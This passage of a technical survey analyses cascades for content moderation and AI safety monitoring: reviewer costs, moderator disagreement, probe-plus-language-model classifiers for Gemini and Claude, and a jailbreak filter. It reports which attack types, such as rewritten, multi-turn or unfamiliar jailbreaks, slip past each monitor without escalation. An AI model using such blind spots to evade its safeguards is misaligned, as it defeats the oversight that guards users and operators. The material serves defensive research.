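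| Language model | Text: best single signal | Text: combined | Video: best single signal | Video: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.857 | 0.898 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.828 | 0.863 | 0.625 | 0.664 |
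| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | – | 0.748 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | – | – | 0.708 | 0.707 |

On text, the combined model ranked errors better for all seven language models, though the gain was tiny for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini. On video, it did better for three of the nine models and slightly or clearly worse for the rest, but the video test sets had only 45 errors each, so small differences mean little. Bachar and colleagues also tested removing one group of signals at a time. Costs usually rose the most without the digit probabilities, and they rose by roughly 5% to 15% without the stated confidence.

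For GPT-4o mini on text, the combined model was a large improvement over the top-two margin. The published scores imply that escalating by the margin sent 331 of about 900 decisions to review and caught about 117 of the 150 errors, while the combined model sent 148 and caught about 105.

### What a review is worth

Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error. They based the first on reviewers' time and pay, and the second on the revenue lost when customers leave because of undetected errors. This leaves out harm to the people who see the content. Their cost formula is

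C = c_mis × (errors trusted) + (c_rev − c_mis) × (errors escalated) + c_rev × (correct decisions escalated)

where c_mis is the cost of an error and c_rev the cost of a review. By this formula, the combined model cut the cost for GPT-4o mini on text from $132 to $38, or by 71%.

But the formula overstates the benefit of review because it counts the avoided cost of each caught error twice. It leaves the error out of the first term, then subtracts c_mis in the second. With c_mis equal to 1, escalating a wrong decision lowers C by 1.36, although the real saving is 0.36.

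Ordinarily, the total cost is the cost of missed errors plus the cost of reviews. For GPT-4o mini, this total is about 245 for the top-two margin (33 missed errors and 331 reviews) and 140 for the combined model (45 missed errors and 148 reviews). Trusting every decision without review costs 150. The combined model's total is 43% lower than the margin's but only 7% lower than the total with no review, and the margin's is much higher than the total with no review.

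At this cost per review, a review team breaks even only if at least 64% of the decisions it receives are wrong. By the same reconstruction, the combined model's share was 71% for GPT-4o mini and 67% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, but between about 49% and 62% for the other five language models. A cut-off tuned on the ordinary cost would escalate fewer items and might do better. The published check of other cost ratios doesn't help, because it shows GPT-4o mini's cost falling from 78 to 38 as reviews become more expensive, which is impossible under the formula.

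Distance from the threshold can't justify a review at this cost either, because 0.64 is above the limit of 0.5 that Chow's rule sets for calibrated scores. In the forum, a review costs only 0.05 times as much as a miss and 0.20 times as much as a false alarm. A company with expensive reviewers and cheap errors needs a signal that can find decisions more likely to be wrong than right.

Bachar and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the language models to reason step by step before answering. It inflated the models' confidence and harmed calibration, so the researchers left it out of the reported results and gave no figures for the effect. The finding is consistent with the behavior of the reasoning guard that gave 99.8% of its scores as 0 or 1. Once a model has argued for one label, even badly, there may be little doubt about the next token.

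### Confidence from System One models

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, October 2026) tests Jev and Laya, two models that take ordinary text as input but return a choice with probabilities instead of a written answer. Both also return a separate confidence value, and the results concern this value, not the margin.

The table shows the results when a system automates only decisions with a confidence of at least 0.8. ModerationBench consists of posts from the social network Bluesky. OLID and HateXplain test for offensive language. In HateModerate and PluRule, the model must also pick the rule that a post breaks, which is much harder.

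| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy, all decisions | Share automated | Accuracy, automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModerationBench | Jev | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| ModerationBench | Laya | 66.0% | 19.2% | 63.4% |
| OLID | Jev | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| HateXplain | Jev | 66.1% | 48.3% | 74.9% |
| HateModerate | Jev | 51.0% | 35.5% | 75.8% |
| HateModerate | Laya | 22.0% | 5.2% | 27.9% |
| PluRule, six communities | Jev | 65.1% | 45.0% | 79.5% |
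| PluRule, six communities | Laya | 36.7% | 2.0% | 49.6% |

Jev's confident decisions were more accurate than its decisions overall on every benchmark. On ModerationBench, the 28.1% of decisions below the cut-off contained about 69% of its errors. Whether the confident decisions are reliable enough to automate depends on the task. On HateXplain, a quarter of them were wrong.

Laya's confidence was of little use for choosing which items to send to reviewers. On ModerationBench, its confident decisions were less accurate than its decisions overall, so a reviewer would have found more errors in a random sample than in the same number of low-confidence items. On PluRule, its confidence distinguished errors from correct decisions no better than chance in two of six settings. It was also 7 to 21 percentage points too low on average, the only one of these faults that recalibration could correct.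 An operator has to test a confidence output on labeled traffic before using it to choose items for review, even if another model's output of the same type has worked well.

### How often reviewers disagree

No benchmark label can show how well moderators decide the items they receive. The formula for combined accuracy needs only a small change to allow for their mistakes:

combined accuracy = classifier accuracy + budget × (review efficiency − reviewer's error rate)

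If the reviewer's error rate on the escalated items is higher than the classifier's, review makes the system less accurate.

*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two audits that give a rough idea of how often moderators disagree. Moderators judged comments from large Reddit communities, and pairs of them disagreed about 13% of the comments in one audit and 23% in the other. Their judgments also differed from what had happened to the comments in 26% to 28% of cases.

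If two moderators make mistakes independently, each with probability q, they disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). A disagreement rate of 13% then implies an error rate of about 7%, and a disagreement rate of 23% implies about 13%. These error rates may be underestimates, because two moderators who make the same mistake agree.

If a perfect reviewer checked the 28.1% of Jev's ModerationBench decisions that fall below the cut-off, accuracy would rise from 86.7% to 95.9%. A reviewer with a 13% error rate would raise it to 92.2%, losing about 40% of the simulated benefit. A reviewer who got about a third of these posts wrong would provide no benefit, because Jev's own error rate on them is about 33%.

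A one-third error rate would be high for ordinary comments, but escalated comments are likely to be harder. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders across 14 text-classification studies. The models' labels matched those of a held-out human coder much less often on texts that had divided the other coders, and the models also disagreed more with one another on those texts. The studies were not about moderation and did not measure confidence. If the pattern carries over, an escalation band contains a disproportionate share of posts that moderators disagree about, and their average error rate understates how often they err within the band.

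In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. They counted a case as disputed when at least two moderators, human or automated, made opposing decisions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of actions, and language models did worse on them than on undisputed ones.

This figure is an imperfect measure of disagreement between reviewers. Nearly half of the disputed actions were in cases involving a bot, where typically the bot removed a comment and a human restored it. Escalation is meant to let reviewers correct a classifier in this way. Disputes between humans alone accounted for about 7.3% of all actions. However, the logs record a dispute only if a second moderator looked at the case, so they miss disagreements that a second review would have revealed. When one human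 moderator reversed another, the moderator who made the reversal had 51 more days of experience on average.

Common benchmarks contain few items that annotators disagree about. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) relabeled a sample of tweets from OffensEval, a competition in detecting offensive language, and found high or very high agreement among annotators on more than 90% of them. A simulated reviewer who always matches the label is fairly realistic for tweets like these, but less realistic for posts near a threshold in live traffic.

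Platforms can ask several moderators to judge the posts they are likely to disagree about. Koshy and colleagues built Venire, a tool that predicts how each member of a moderation team would judge a case and recommends a vote when it predicts disagreement. In a simulation on a public toxicity dataset, sending a third of cases to a panel gave almost the same consistency as sending all of them. With panels of three, that would take about 1.7 decisions per case instead of 3. On a smaller dataset, where crowdworkers enforced a real Reddit rule, the same result required sending 60% of cases to a panel, or 2.2 decisions per case. Consistent decisions can still be wrong, but consistency matters to users who see one post removed and a similar one left up.

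Distance from the threshold is not the best signal for choosing which cases to send to human reviewers. Koshy and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Raghu and colleagues that a model trained to predict disagreement directly is more accurate than a calculation of disagreement from a classifier's probability. A probability of 0.5 can mean that half of all moderators would remove the post, or that all moderators would make the same decision but the classifier can't predict which one.

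### Why the margin is small

Suppose three posts in the forum each score 0.18, just below the threshold of 0.20. One is the reply "See you tomorrow night", which could be a threat or a plan for dinner. Another offers a hunting knife for sale, and the forum bans weapon sales without defining "weapon". The third contains an unusual misspelling of a slur. All three have the same margin, but a moderator can help much more with some than with others.

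The reply lacks context. A moderator who can open the thread will probably understand it immediately, but one who sees only the four words the classifier saw can only guess. Alipour and colleagues found that disputes were especially common over trolling and brigading (coordinated raids on a community), where a user's intent is hard to read from the comment. Giving the classifier the thread would also help it with later posts.

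The knife post falls under an unclear policy. One moderator can decide it, but a colleague may decide the next one differently, and neither is clearly wrong. Clarifying the rule, or voting on it once and recording the result, does more than repeated individual reviews. Past decisions can also help the classifier. In the PluRule test on held-out comments, when Jev received only the written rules, it had a confidence of at least 0.8 in 34.4% of its decisions, and 70.8% of those were right. When it also received up to five similar comments with the moderators' decisions, the share rose to 46.6% and the accuracy to 81.2%. The system could automate more decisions with fewer errors among them, without additional review.

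With the misspelled slur, the weakness is in the model. Almost any moderator would recognise the word, so review works nearly as well as the perfect-reviewer simulations assume, and the moderator's label can help to retrain the classifier. However, weak models also make mistakes on posts far from the threshold, which never reach the moderator. Kivlichan and colleagues warned that classifiers which rely on particular words can be wrong with high confidence about reclaimed slurs, or about posts that quote abuse to oppose it.

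Researchers often divide uncertainty into a part that more training data can reduce and a part that it can't, but they disagree about which part includes uncertainty from unclear policy. Kivlichan and colleagues count raters' different readings of the guidelines as irreducible, while Bachar and colleagues count gaps in the policy as reducible because someone can rewrite the policy.

The system by Bachar and colleagues has two inconclusive answers, meant to separate missing evidence from unclear policy. They propose sending posts with too little evidence to senior reviewers and using posts with an unclear policy to improve the guidelines. But a senior reviewer who has no more evidence than the model is still guessing. The language models gave inconclusive answers for fewer than 5% of items. The researchers measured whether these answers reduced costs, but not whether they identified the right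 cause.

A review team can estimate the causes of low confidence from its own decisions. Two moderators would independently judge a random sample of escalated posts, first seeing only the text that the classifier received. If they agree, the text and the rules were probably clear enough, and the most likely cause of the low confidence is a weakness in the model. If they disagree, they can judge the post again after reading the full thread. Agreement then suggests that the text lacked context, while continued disagreement suggests that the rule is unclear.

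## Experiments on escalating to a stronger classifier

A chat service has to decide about a prompt too quickly to consult a human moderator, but it can escalate to a second classifier. Language models make good second classifiers because they handle many kinds of input, but running one on every exchange is expensive. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that a monitor as capable as the monitored model could double the cost of the service.

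An activation probe needs far less computation than a language-model classifier, because the monitored model has already computed the probe's inputs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many. A cascade runs the probe on everything and the language-model classifier on a small share.

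Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, gives the average cost per item as

cost of cascade = c₁ + p × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and p is the share of items escalated. If the first classifier costs 2% as much as the second and escalates 5% of items, the cascade costs 7% as much as running the second on everything.

The errors also add up simply:

errors of cascade = first classifier's errors on the items it keeps + second classifier's errors on the items it receives

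The cascade makes fewer errors than the second classifier alone only if the first does better than the second on the items it keeps, and fewer than the first alone only if the second does better on the escalated items. Both conditions can hold only when the two classifiers make different mistakes.

### A band with two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Such prompts are hard to separate from ordinary security work and coding. The second classifier was a language model with a fixed set of instructions, which returned a verdict without a score. The cascade follows a simple rule:

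- if the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold, allow the prompt
- if it is at or above an upper threshold, treat the prompt as an attack
- otherwise, use the language model's verdict

To choose thresholds, the researchers combined the error rates on several sets of prompts into one weighted average. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Because these weights apply to rates, the importance of a single error also depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a missed attack counts about 100 times as much as a false alarm on an ordinary prompt, even though its weight is a tenth as large.

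The simplest band extends equally far on both sides of the probe's decision threshold, measured in logits. Kramár and colleagues call this suboptimal and describe a way to set the two edges separately:

1. Start by sending every prompt to the language model.
2. Sort the prompts by probe score. For each number k, calculate how much the total error would change if the probe allowed the k lowest-scoring prompts itself.
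3. Do the same for treating the k highest-scoring prompts as attacks.
4. Replace each of the two curves with its lower convex hull, the tightest curve below it that never bends downwards.
5. Move the lower edge up or the upper edge down, whichever adds less error per call saved, and repeat.

This procedure finds the lowest error for each number of calls to the language model. It serves the same purpose as the cost formulas for the band's edges, but it uses the second classifier's actual mistakes instead of assuming a perfect reviewer. The change in step 2 or 3 can be negative because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

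Some points on the resulting curve require choosing at random between two bands. This is risky in a security system because an attacker could resend a prompt until the more lenient band was applied. The point with the lowest error doesn't require this randomization.

On the test prompts, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64% and Flash had 2.04%. The cascade had a lower error than either when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, and sending more raised the error. The researchers report that a cascade beat Flash alone at roughly 1/50 of its cost. The 8% and 1/50 figures may describe different bands around the threshold, because sending 8% of equally long prompts to Flash would cost about 1/12 as much as sending all of them. In an appendix, the share sent to Flash at the best point is about 3%. The saving is large on any of these figures, but its exact size is unclear.

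The error rates on the separate sets of prompts suggest why the combination might help.

| Test prompts | Error measured | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | false alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | false alarms | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | false alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | false alarms | 11.5% | 19.7% |
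| Short attacks | misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks | misses | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | misses | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model | misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe was better on four sets, Flash on four, and they tied on one. Escalating a band of middling scores to Flash can use this difference only where the probe's mistakes fall inside the band. Any rewritten attacks that the probe scored very low never reached Flash. Enough of the probe's mistakes fell inside the band to give the cascade a lower overall error, but many may still have fallen outside it.

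Cascades that used the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second classifier did worse than cascades that used Flash at every cost level, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens. Pro raised fewer false alarms on harmless security questions but missed 16.0% of short attacks, nearly twice as many as Flash.

The error bars are wide, and the 95% intervals of most operating points overlap. One reason is that a probe's accuracy varies with its random starting values, so the researchers trained each type of probe 100 times and kept the version that did best on validation data. A different hundred could have produced a noticeably better or worse probe. For the cascade, they estimated the interval from an approximation:

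cascade error ≈ (1 − f) × probe error + f × language model error

where f is the share escalated. With f at 0.08, this gives 2.59%, which lies between the two classifiers' own errors, as it must for any f. The approximation would be exact if the cascade escalated prompts at random, but the purpose of a band is to escalate the prompts that the probe is likely to get wrong. The published intervals are therefore only a rough guide to the cascade's uncertainty.

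Kramár and colleagues also produced the published curves by trying many thresholds and plotting the results on test data, which makes the best point on each curve look better than it should. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter. The experiment gives good evidence that a band can come close to Flash's accuracy at a small fraction of its cost, but much weaker evidence that it is more accurate than Flash.

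### Bands inside a single probe

The second stage doesn't have to be a separate model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a cascade out of one probe by adding terms to its formula:

s = w₀ + w·z + second-order terms + third-order terms + …

Here z is the list of the monitored model's activations, averaged over the prompt. The first two terms form an ordinary linear probe. The second-order terms multiply pairs of activations, so they can detect two activations that are suspicious only in combination. Higher-order terms do the same for larger groups.

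After each order, the system converts the running total s to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function. If the score is at or below a chosen value τ, or at or above 1 − τ, the system stops. Otherwise, it adds the next order. Suppose τ is 0.2 and the linear probe gives a prompt a total of 0.4, which is a score of 0.60. This is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the system computes the second-order terms. If they add 1.2, the total is 1.6 and the score is 0.83, so the system stops and classifies the prompt as harmful.

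Stopping early works only if every partial sum is a usable classifier. The researchers therefore started from a trained linear probe and trained the polynomial one order at a time, with all earlier weights frozen. When they trained all the orders at once, the partial sums were unreliable.

In experiments on four language models, each extra order had about 64 times as many parameters as the linear probe, so a full fifth-order polynomial had about 257 times as many. The cascade often matched the full polynomial's F1 on WildGuardMix while using, on average, only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

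The full polynomial was only slightly better than the linear probe. It raised F1 on the test set from 88.0% to 88.9% for Gemma 3, from 85.5% to 85.6% for Qwen3, from 86.7% to 88.1% for gpt-oss and from 83.2% to 84.5% for Llama 3.2. The gains were larger for some categories of harmful prompt, and adding orders sometimes made the results worse. One likely reason for the small overall gains is that every order uses the same averaged activations. If averaging has lost the one harmful sentence in a long prompt, extra terms can't recover it, but a separate language model can read the original prompt. Oldfield and colleagues suggest that a language model could serve as a final stage after the polynomial.

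### One-sided escalation

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic developed a different kind of cascade to stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their classifiers score the user's prompt together with the response so far, and keep scoring as the model writes. In the first version, both stages were language models, and the first cost about a third as much to run as the second.

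The researchers set the second stage's threshold so that it alone would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards. At that threshold, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second. This reverses the order of decisions in the Gemini work, where a weighted error determined the band. Here the operator first decides how few known attacks the first stage may miss, then runs the second stage as often as that requires.

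The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than a single classifier that checked every exchange. A newer second-stage model alone reduced compute threefold, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade and other changes. The first stage used about 77% of the cascade's compute, as Cunningham and colleagues also report. It checks every exchange and uses 0.33 times as much compute on each as the second stage would. The second stage receives only a tenth of exchanges, so it adds an average of 0.10 per exchange on the same scale.

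### Why a high first-stage score leads to escalation

The second stage checks an exchange before the system refuses it, however high the first stage scored it. The main reason is that harm is rare. Blocking everything the first stage flagged would have meant refusing about 10% of traffic, whereas the whole system refused 0.036%, or roughly one in 280 of the flagged exchanges.

An upper threshold would have to be extremely close to 1 to avoid blocking many harmless exchanges. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, an exchange with a score of 0.99, calibrated on balanced data, has only about a 1% chance of being harmful. The classifier also scores a response repeatedly as the model writes it, and a single score above the threshold would cut it off, so a long harmless response has many chances to be blocked by mistake.

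An upper threshold would also save very little. In the final version of the system, the first stage escalated 5.5% of traffic, so blocking the highest-scoring 0.05% of traffic without a second look would save less than 1% of second-stage calls. This agrees with the cost formula, in which the upper edge of a band approaches 1 when a review costs far less than a false alarm.

In one-sided escalation, if the second stage decides alone, the system refuses an exchange only when both stages flag it. It can't catch anything the second stage would miss, so it can only be more accurate than the second stage by raising fewer false alarms. A band with two thresholds doesn't have this limit. In the Gemini cascade, the system can treat a high-scoring prompt as an attack based on the probe alone, so it can catch attacks that Flash misses. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade could miss fewer attacks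 than the language model alone while using it for less than 10% of prompts.

### Combining the two scores

Cunningham and colleagues' final system avoids that drawback by keeping the first score. A linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 monitors every exchange and escalates those above its threshold to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller language model. The system then decides from a weighted sum of the two logits:

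z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 4, which is a score of 0.98. If the second classifier gives it a logit of −6, the weighted sum is −0.5 and the final score is 0.38, so a strongly negative logit from the second classifier can outweigh the probe's. If the second classifier gives it −1, which alone would be a score of 0.27, the weighted sum is 1.75 and the final score is 0.85.

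Combining scores helps because a probe and a separate classifier make different mistakes. The researchers measured this on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used in training. The probe's rankings agreed less with a separate language model's than two separate language models' rankings agreed with each other. The best pair, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, missed fewer attacks than the Haiku-based classifier paired with a smaller language model. A cascade of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier also missed fewer attacks than that classifier alone, with about 1/100 of its compute. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the test exchanges, which favours the pairs somewhat, but equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair.

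The table compares the three designs. Compute is shown relative to an older Anthropic system, whose compute is set at 100. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack method that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the red-teamers' eight target questions.

| System | Traffic sent to second stage | Compute | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
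| Single classifier | – | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 queries |
| Cascade starting with a language model | about 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 queries |
| Cascade starting with a probe | about 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 queries |

The last step reduced compute about eightfold, and the compute formula accounts for nearly all of the reduction. The earlier cascade used about 0.43 times the second stage's compute per exchange. With a probe that uses almost no compute, nearly all that remains is running the second stage on the 5.5% of exchanges that are escalated, which lowers the figure to 0.055.

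The final system's refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, when the classifiers ran on live traffic for evaluation. They flagged about one in 2,000 queries (0.05%), so the false alarm rate was at most about that. This is far below the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's first system of this kind, but slightly above the rate for the earlier cascade. The flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the classifiers missed.

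The red-teaming results are better evidence on that point, but they don't establish that the final system is the most robust. One finding in 198,000 queries is consistent with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the observed rates of the other two systems. The questions and the payments to testers also changed between rounds. The results do support the weaker claim that cutting compute roughly fortyfold caused no visible loss of robustness.

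### A band that reduced cost but not errors

Mayoral-Vilches tested escalating when a score falls within a middle band, using a model of about 4 billion parameters from his own company, Alias Robotics. The model can answer a security question quickly, by returning a score from a single pass over the text, or slowly, by writing out an answer. The cascade uses the fast score first and switches to a written answer when the score is between 0.3 and 0.7.

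One test used 2,000 harmful requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark and 210 harmless requests with similar wording.

| Method | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Requests needing a written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast score, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% | none |
| Fast score, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% | none |
| Cascade | 94.4% | 14.8% | about 34% |
| Written answer for every request | 96.6% | 14.3% | all |

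The cascade avoided about two thirds of the written answers, but it caught fewer harmful requests than the second method alone and flagged slightly more harmless ones. A fresh run on 510 of the requests gave the same ordering.

The placement of the band explains much of this result. Outside the band, the cascade flagged any request that scored above 0.2, so the decision threshold was not in the band. The cascade immediately flagged a request that scored 0.25, but sent one that scored 0.50 to the stronger classifier, which might clear it. About 20 harmless requests scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and they make up most of the cascade's 31 false alarms.

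The second opinion could only clear requests, because every request in the band was already above the 0.2 threshold. Compared with the fast score alone at that threshold, the cascade used written answers for about 750 requests and cleared about 25, of which about 22 were harmful and three harmless. A band that started below 0.2 would have sent doubtful requests on both sides of the threshold for a second opinion, but would have required more written answers.

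### When the classifiers' errors differ

Mayoral-Vilches ran the same kind of comparison on other tasks, with mixed results. The table gives plain accuracy for refusal detection and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) for the other tasks.

| Task | Fast score | Written answer | Cascade | Share escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerable code | 84.1% | 88.8% | 90.2% | 36% |
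| Judging whether an AI agent's actions were risky | 73.7% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 9% |
| Detecting phishing emails | 92.5% | 60.1% | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Detecting refusals by a language model | 96.5% | 76.7% | 82.3% | not given |

The code task shows how much a cascade could gain when the two methods make different errors. Of 251 pieces of code, only the fast method was right on 20, only the written answer was right on 33, and both were wrong on eight. The written answer was right on 223 in total, and a perfect rule for choosing between the two methods would have been right on 243. The cascade was right on 226, a gain of three over written answers out of a possible 20. With so few cases, this gain could easily be chance (the 95% interval for the difference is −2.4 to 5.5 percentage points).

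Escalation failed for a different reason in refusal detection, where written answers missed almost half of the refusals and the cascade was 14 points less accurate than the fast score alone. In a related test on 600 responses from a different model, distance from 0.5 was very good at identifying the fast method's errors. About 29 of the 31 errors were among the 15% of responses that scored between 0.3 and 0.7. But the fast method was still right on about 68% of those responses, so a second classifier had to be more accurate than that to help.

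An operator can check for both problems before building a cascade by running both classifiers on every item in a labeled sample, including items far outside the planned band. The number of items that only one classifier gets right, which can't be worked out from overall accuracies, is the most that any cascade could gain. Counting those items separately inside and outside the band shows whether escalating by score would send the right ones to the stronger classifier.

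### Learned routers

A score band escalates items when the first classifier is uncertain about them, whereas a learned router uses a separate model or features of the item to choose a classifier for each one. Cunningham and colleagues cite HybridLLM, which uses a small language model to send each query to a smaller or larger one, and AutoMix, which combines confidence scores with learned routing. Both were built to answer general questions more cheaply.

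A simpler router uses only the topic. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's safeguards use a fast classifier to find content related to biology, and only that content goes to a second classifier that uses more compute. A student's question about cell division goes to the second stage even though it is plainly harmless. But the first classifier only has to recognise biology, which is easier than judging harm, and routing doesn't depend on its confidence about harm. The compute needed depends on how common the topic is, so this approach suits a narrow danger better than general moderation.

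A learned router can treat two items with the same score differently. In the Gemini results, the probe missed twice as many attacks spread over a conversation as Flash did, but Flash missed more than three times as many known jailbreaks as the probe did. This suggests that a router that recognised conversations could help by sending more of them to Flash, whatever their scores. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that learned rules might beat their thresholds, but they preferred a method that works with any trained probe and needs no further training.

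A router is hard to train mainly because it has to learn from items on which the two classifiers disagree, and good classifiers seldom disagree on ordinary traffic. The Gemini probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, so 1,000 labeled prompts would produce about seven false alarms, and Flash would wrongly flag some of the same prompts. Setting two thresholds takes far fewer examples than training a router with thousands of parameters.

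An operator can also train a better score and keep the plain band. In the phishing test, the model labeled every email safe when it directly answered a single question about risk, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. Mayoral-Vilches then asked it six narrower questions and fitted a logistic regression to the answers from 500 labeled emails, which weights the answers and combines them into one probability. That raised balanced accuracy to 92.5%. Sending the eight least certain of 1,000 emails for a written answer added 0.4 percentage points. A simple check of web domains and hosting, with no neural network, reached 91.8%.

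None of these experiments compares a learned router with a band around the threshold on the same moderation traffic. The closest comparison is the image tests by Jitkrittum and colleagues, in which learned rules helped most when the second model was weak on a recognisable group of items.

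## Tests under changed inputs: jailbreak and malware detection

These cascades use bands and routing rules chosen using labeled examples. A deployed screening system also receives inputs unlike those examples, such as a new type of scam or a new malware family. Under this distribution shift, guarantees that assume stable data no longer hold. An unfamiliar harmful item does little damage if it scores near the threshold, because a reviewer will see it. If it scores far below the threshold, the system confidently treats it as harmless and no reviewer sees it.

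### Why an unfamiliar item can score far from the threshold

Many fast text classifiers work by counting words. Suppose one starts with a logit of −2 and adds a weight for each word in its vocabulary: 2.5 for "prize", 1.5 for "claim" and zero for "your". The message "claim your prize" gets a logit of 2, which is a score of 0.88. A new scam that shares no words with the training data stays at −2, which is a score of 0.12. If the threshold is 0.5 and the system sends scores from 0.35 to 0.65 to review, it allows the new scam without review.

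A friendly message can also score 0.12 because its words carry small weights that cancel out. It is as far from the threshold as the scam, but only the friendly message's score is based on any evidence.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, can assign almost full confidence to predictions on inputs unlike any in their training data. Each unit in a ReLU network replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each.

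If we scale an input up without limit, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the logit changes at a constant rate. For example, if the logit is 0.8t − 0.5, where t is the scale, the score is 0.57 at t = 1, 0.97 at t = 5 and 0.9994 at t = 10. The proof covers almost every direction of scaling, under a mild condition on the network's weights.

With temperature scaling, the score still approaches 1 as t grows, only more slowly. At a temperature of 2, the score at t = 10 falls to 0.977, but at t = 20 it is 0.9996. Hein and colleagues point out that a reject option doesn't catch these inputs either, because it relies on the same output.

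The proof assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to image or text moderation, where pixel values are bounded and prompts are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The theorem still shows that a large distance from the threshold is not, in general, evidence that a network was trained on similar inputs.

### A jailbreak filter tested on new sources

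Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, measured how often a cascade makes confident errors on unfamiliar attacks. Their system, GuardChain, screens prompts for jailbreaks in three stages:

1. A filter looks for known suspicious text patterns.
2. LightGBM, a set of decision trees, scores the prompt from its words and short character sequences. It blocks prompts that score above 0.65, allows those below 0.35 and escalates the rest.
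3. Mamba-130M, a small language model that runs on a graphics processor, decides the escalated prompts.

The band in the second stage is therefore a margin of 0.15 on each side of 0.5.

The researchers collected 43,523 prompts from nine public sources, 55% of them malicious. For the first test, they mixed all the sources and split the prompts at random, so the test prompts resembled the training prompts. For the second, they trained LightGBM on four sources and tested it on the other five, which contained 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. For the third, they altered the spelling and characters of the prompts from the first test. The table gives F1 for each test.

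| System | Familiar sources | Held-out sources | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 |
| Pattern filter and LightGBM | 0.909 | 0.435 | 0.942 |
| All three stages | 0.911 | 0.573 | 0.942 |
| Mamba alone | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 |
| Flagging every prompt | 0.697 | 0.985 | 0.697 |

On the held-out sources, LightGBM caught only 26% of attacks. The cascade escalated 20.3% of prompts, which raised F1 from 0.435 to 0.573, still far below Mamba's 0.981. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 reduced the cascade's F1 to 0.478.

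Majhi and colleagues report that 72.2% of these attacks (2,307 of 3,196) got benign scores confident enough to avoid escalation, but their published counts imply a somewhat lower share. The 2,307 includes every attack that the first two stages would allow on their own, even those inside the escalation band. After Mamba decided the escalated prompts, the cascade missed 1,910 attacks. Mamba alone missed about 80 of the 3,196, so between 1,830 and 1,910 attacks, or 57% to 60% of the total, were missed without ever reaching it.

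Here, more than half of the attacks passed without any further check, which is much worse than the ordinary miscalibration of guard models. The guards that Liu and colleagues tested were also poorly calibrated on jailbreak prompts, but partly because they were underconfident.

### How much the last stage had already seen

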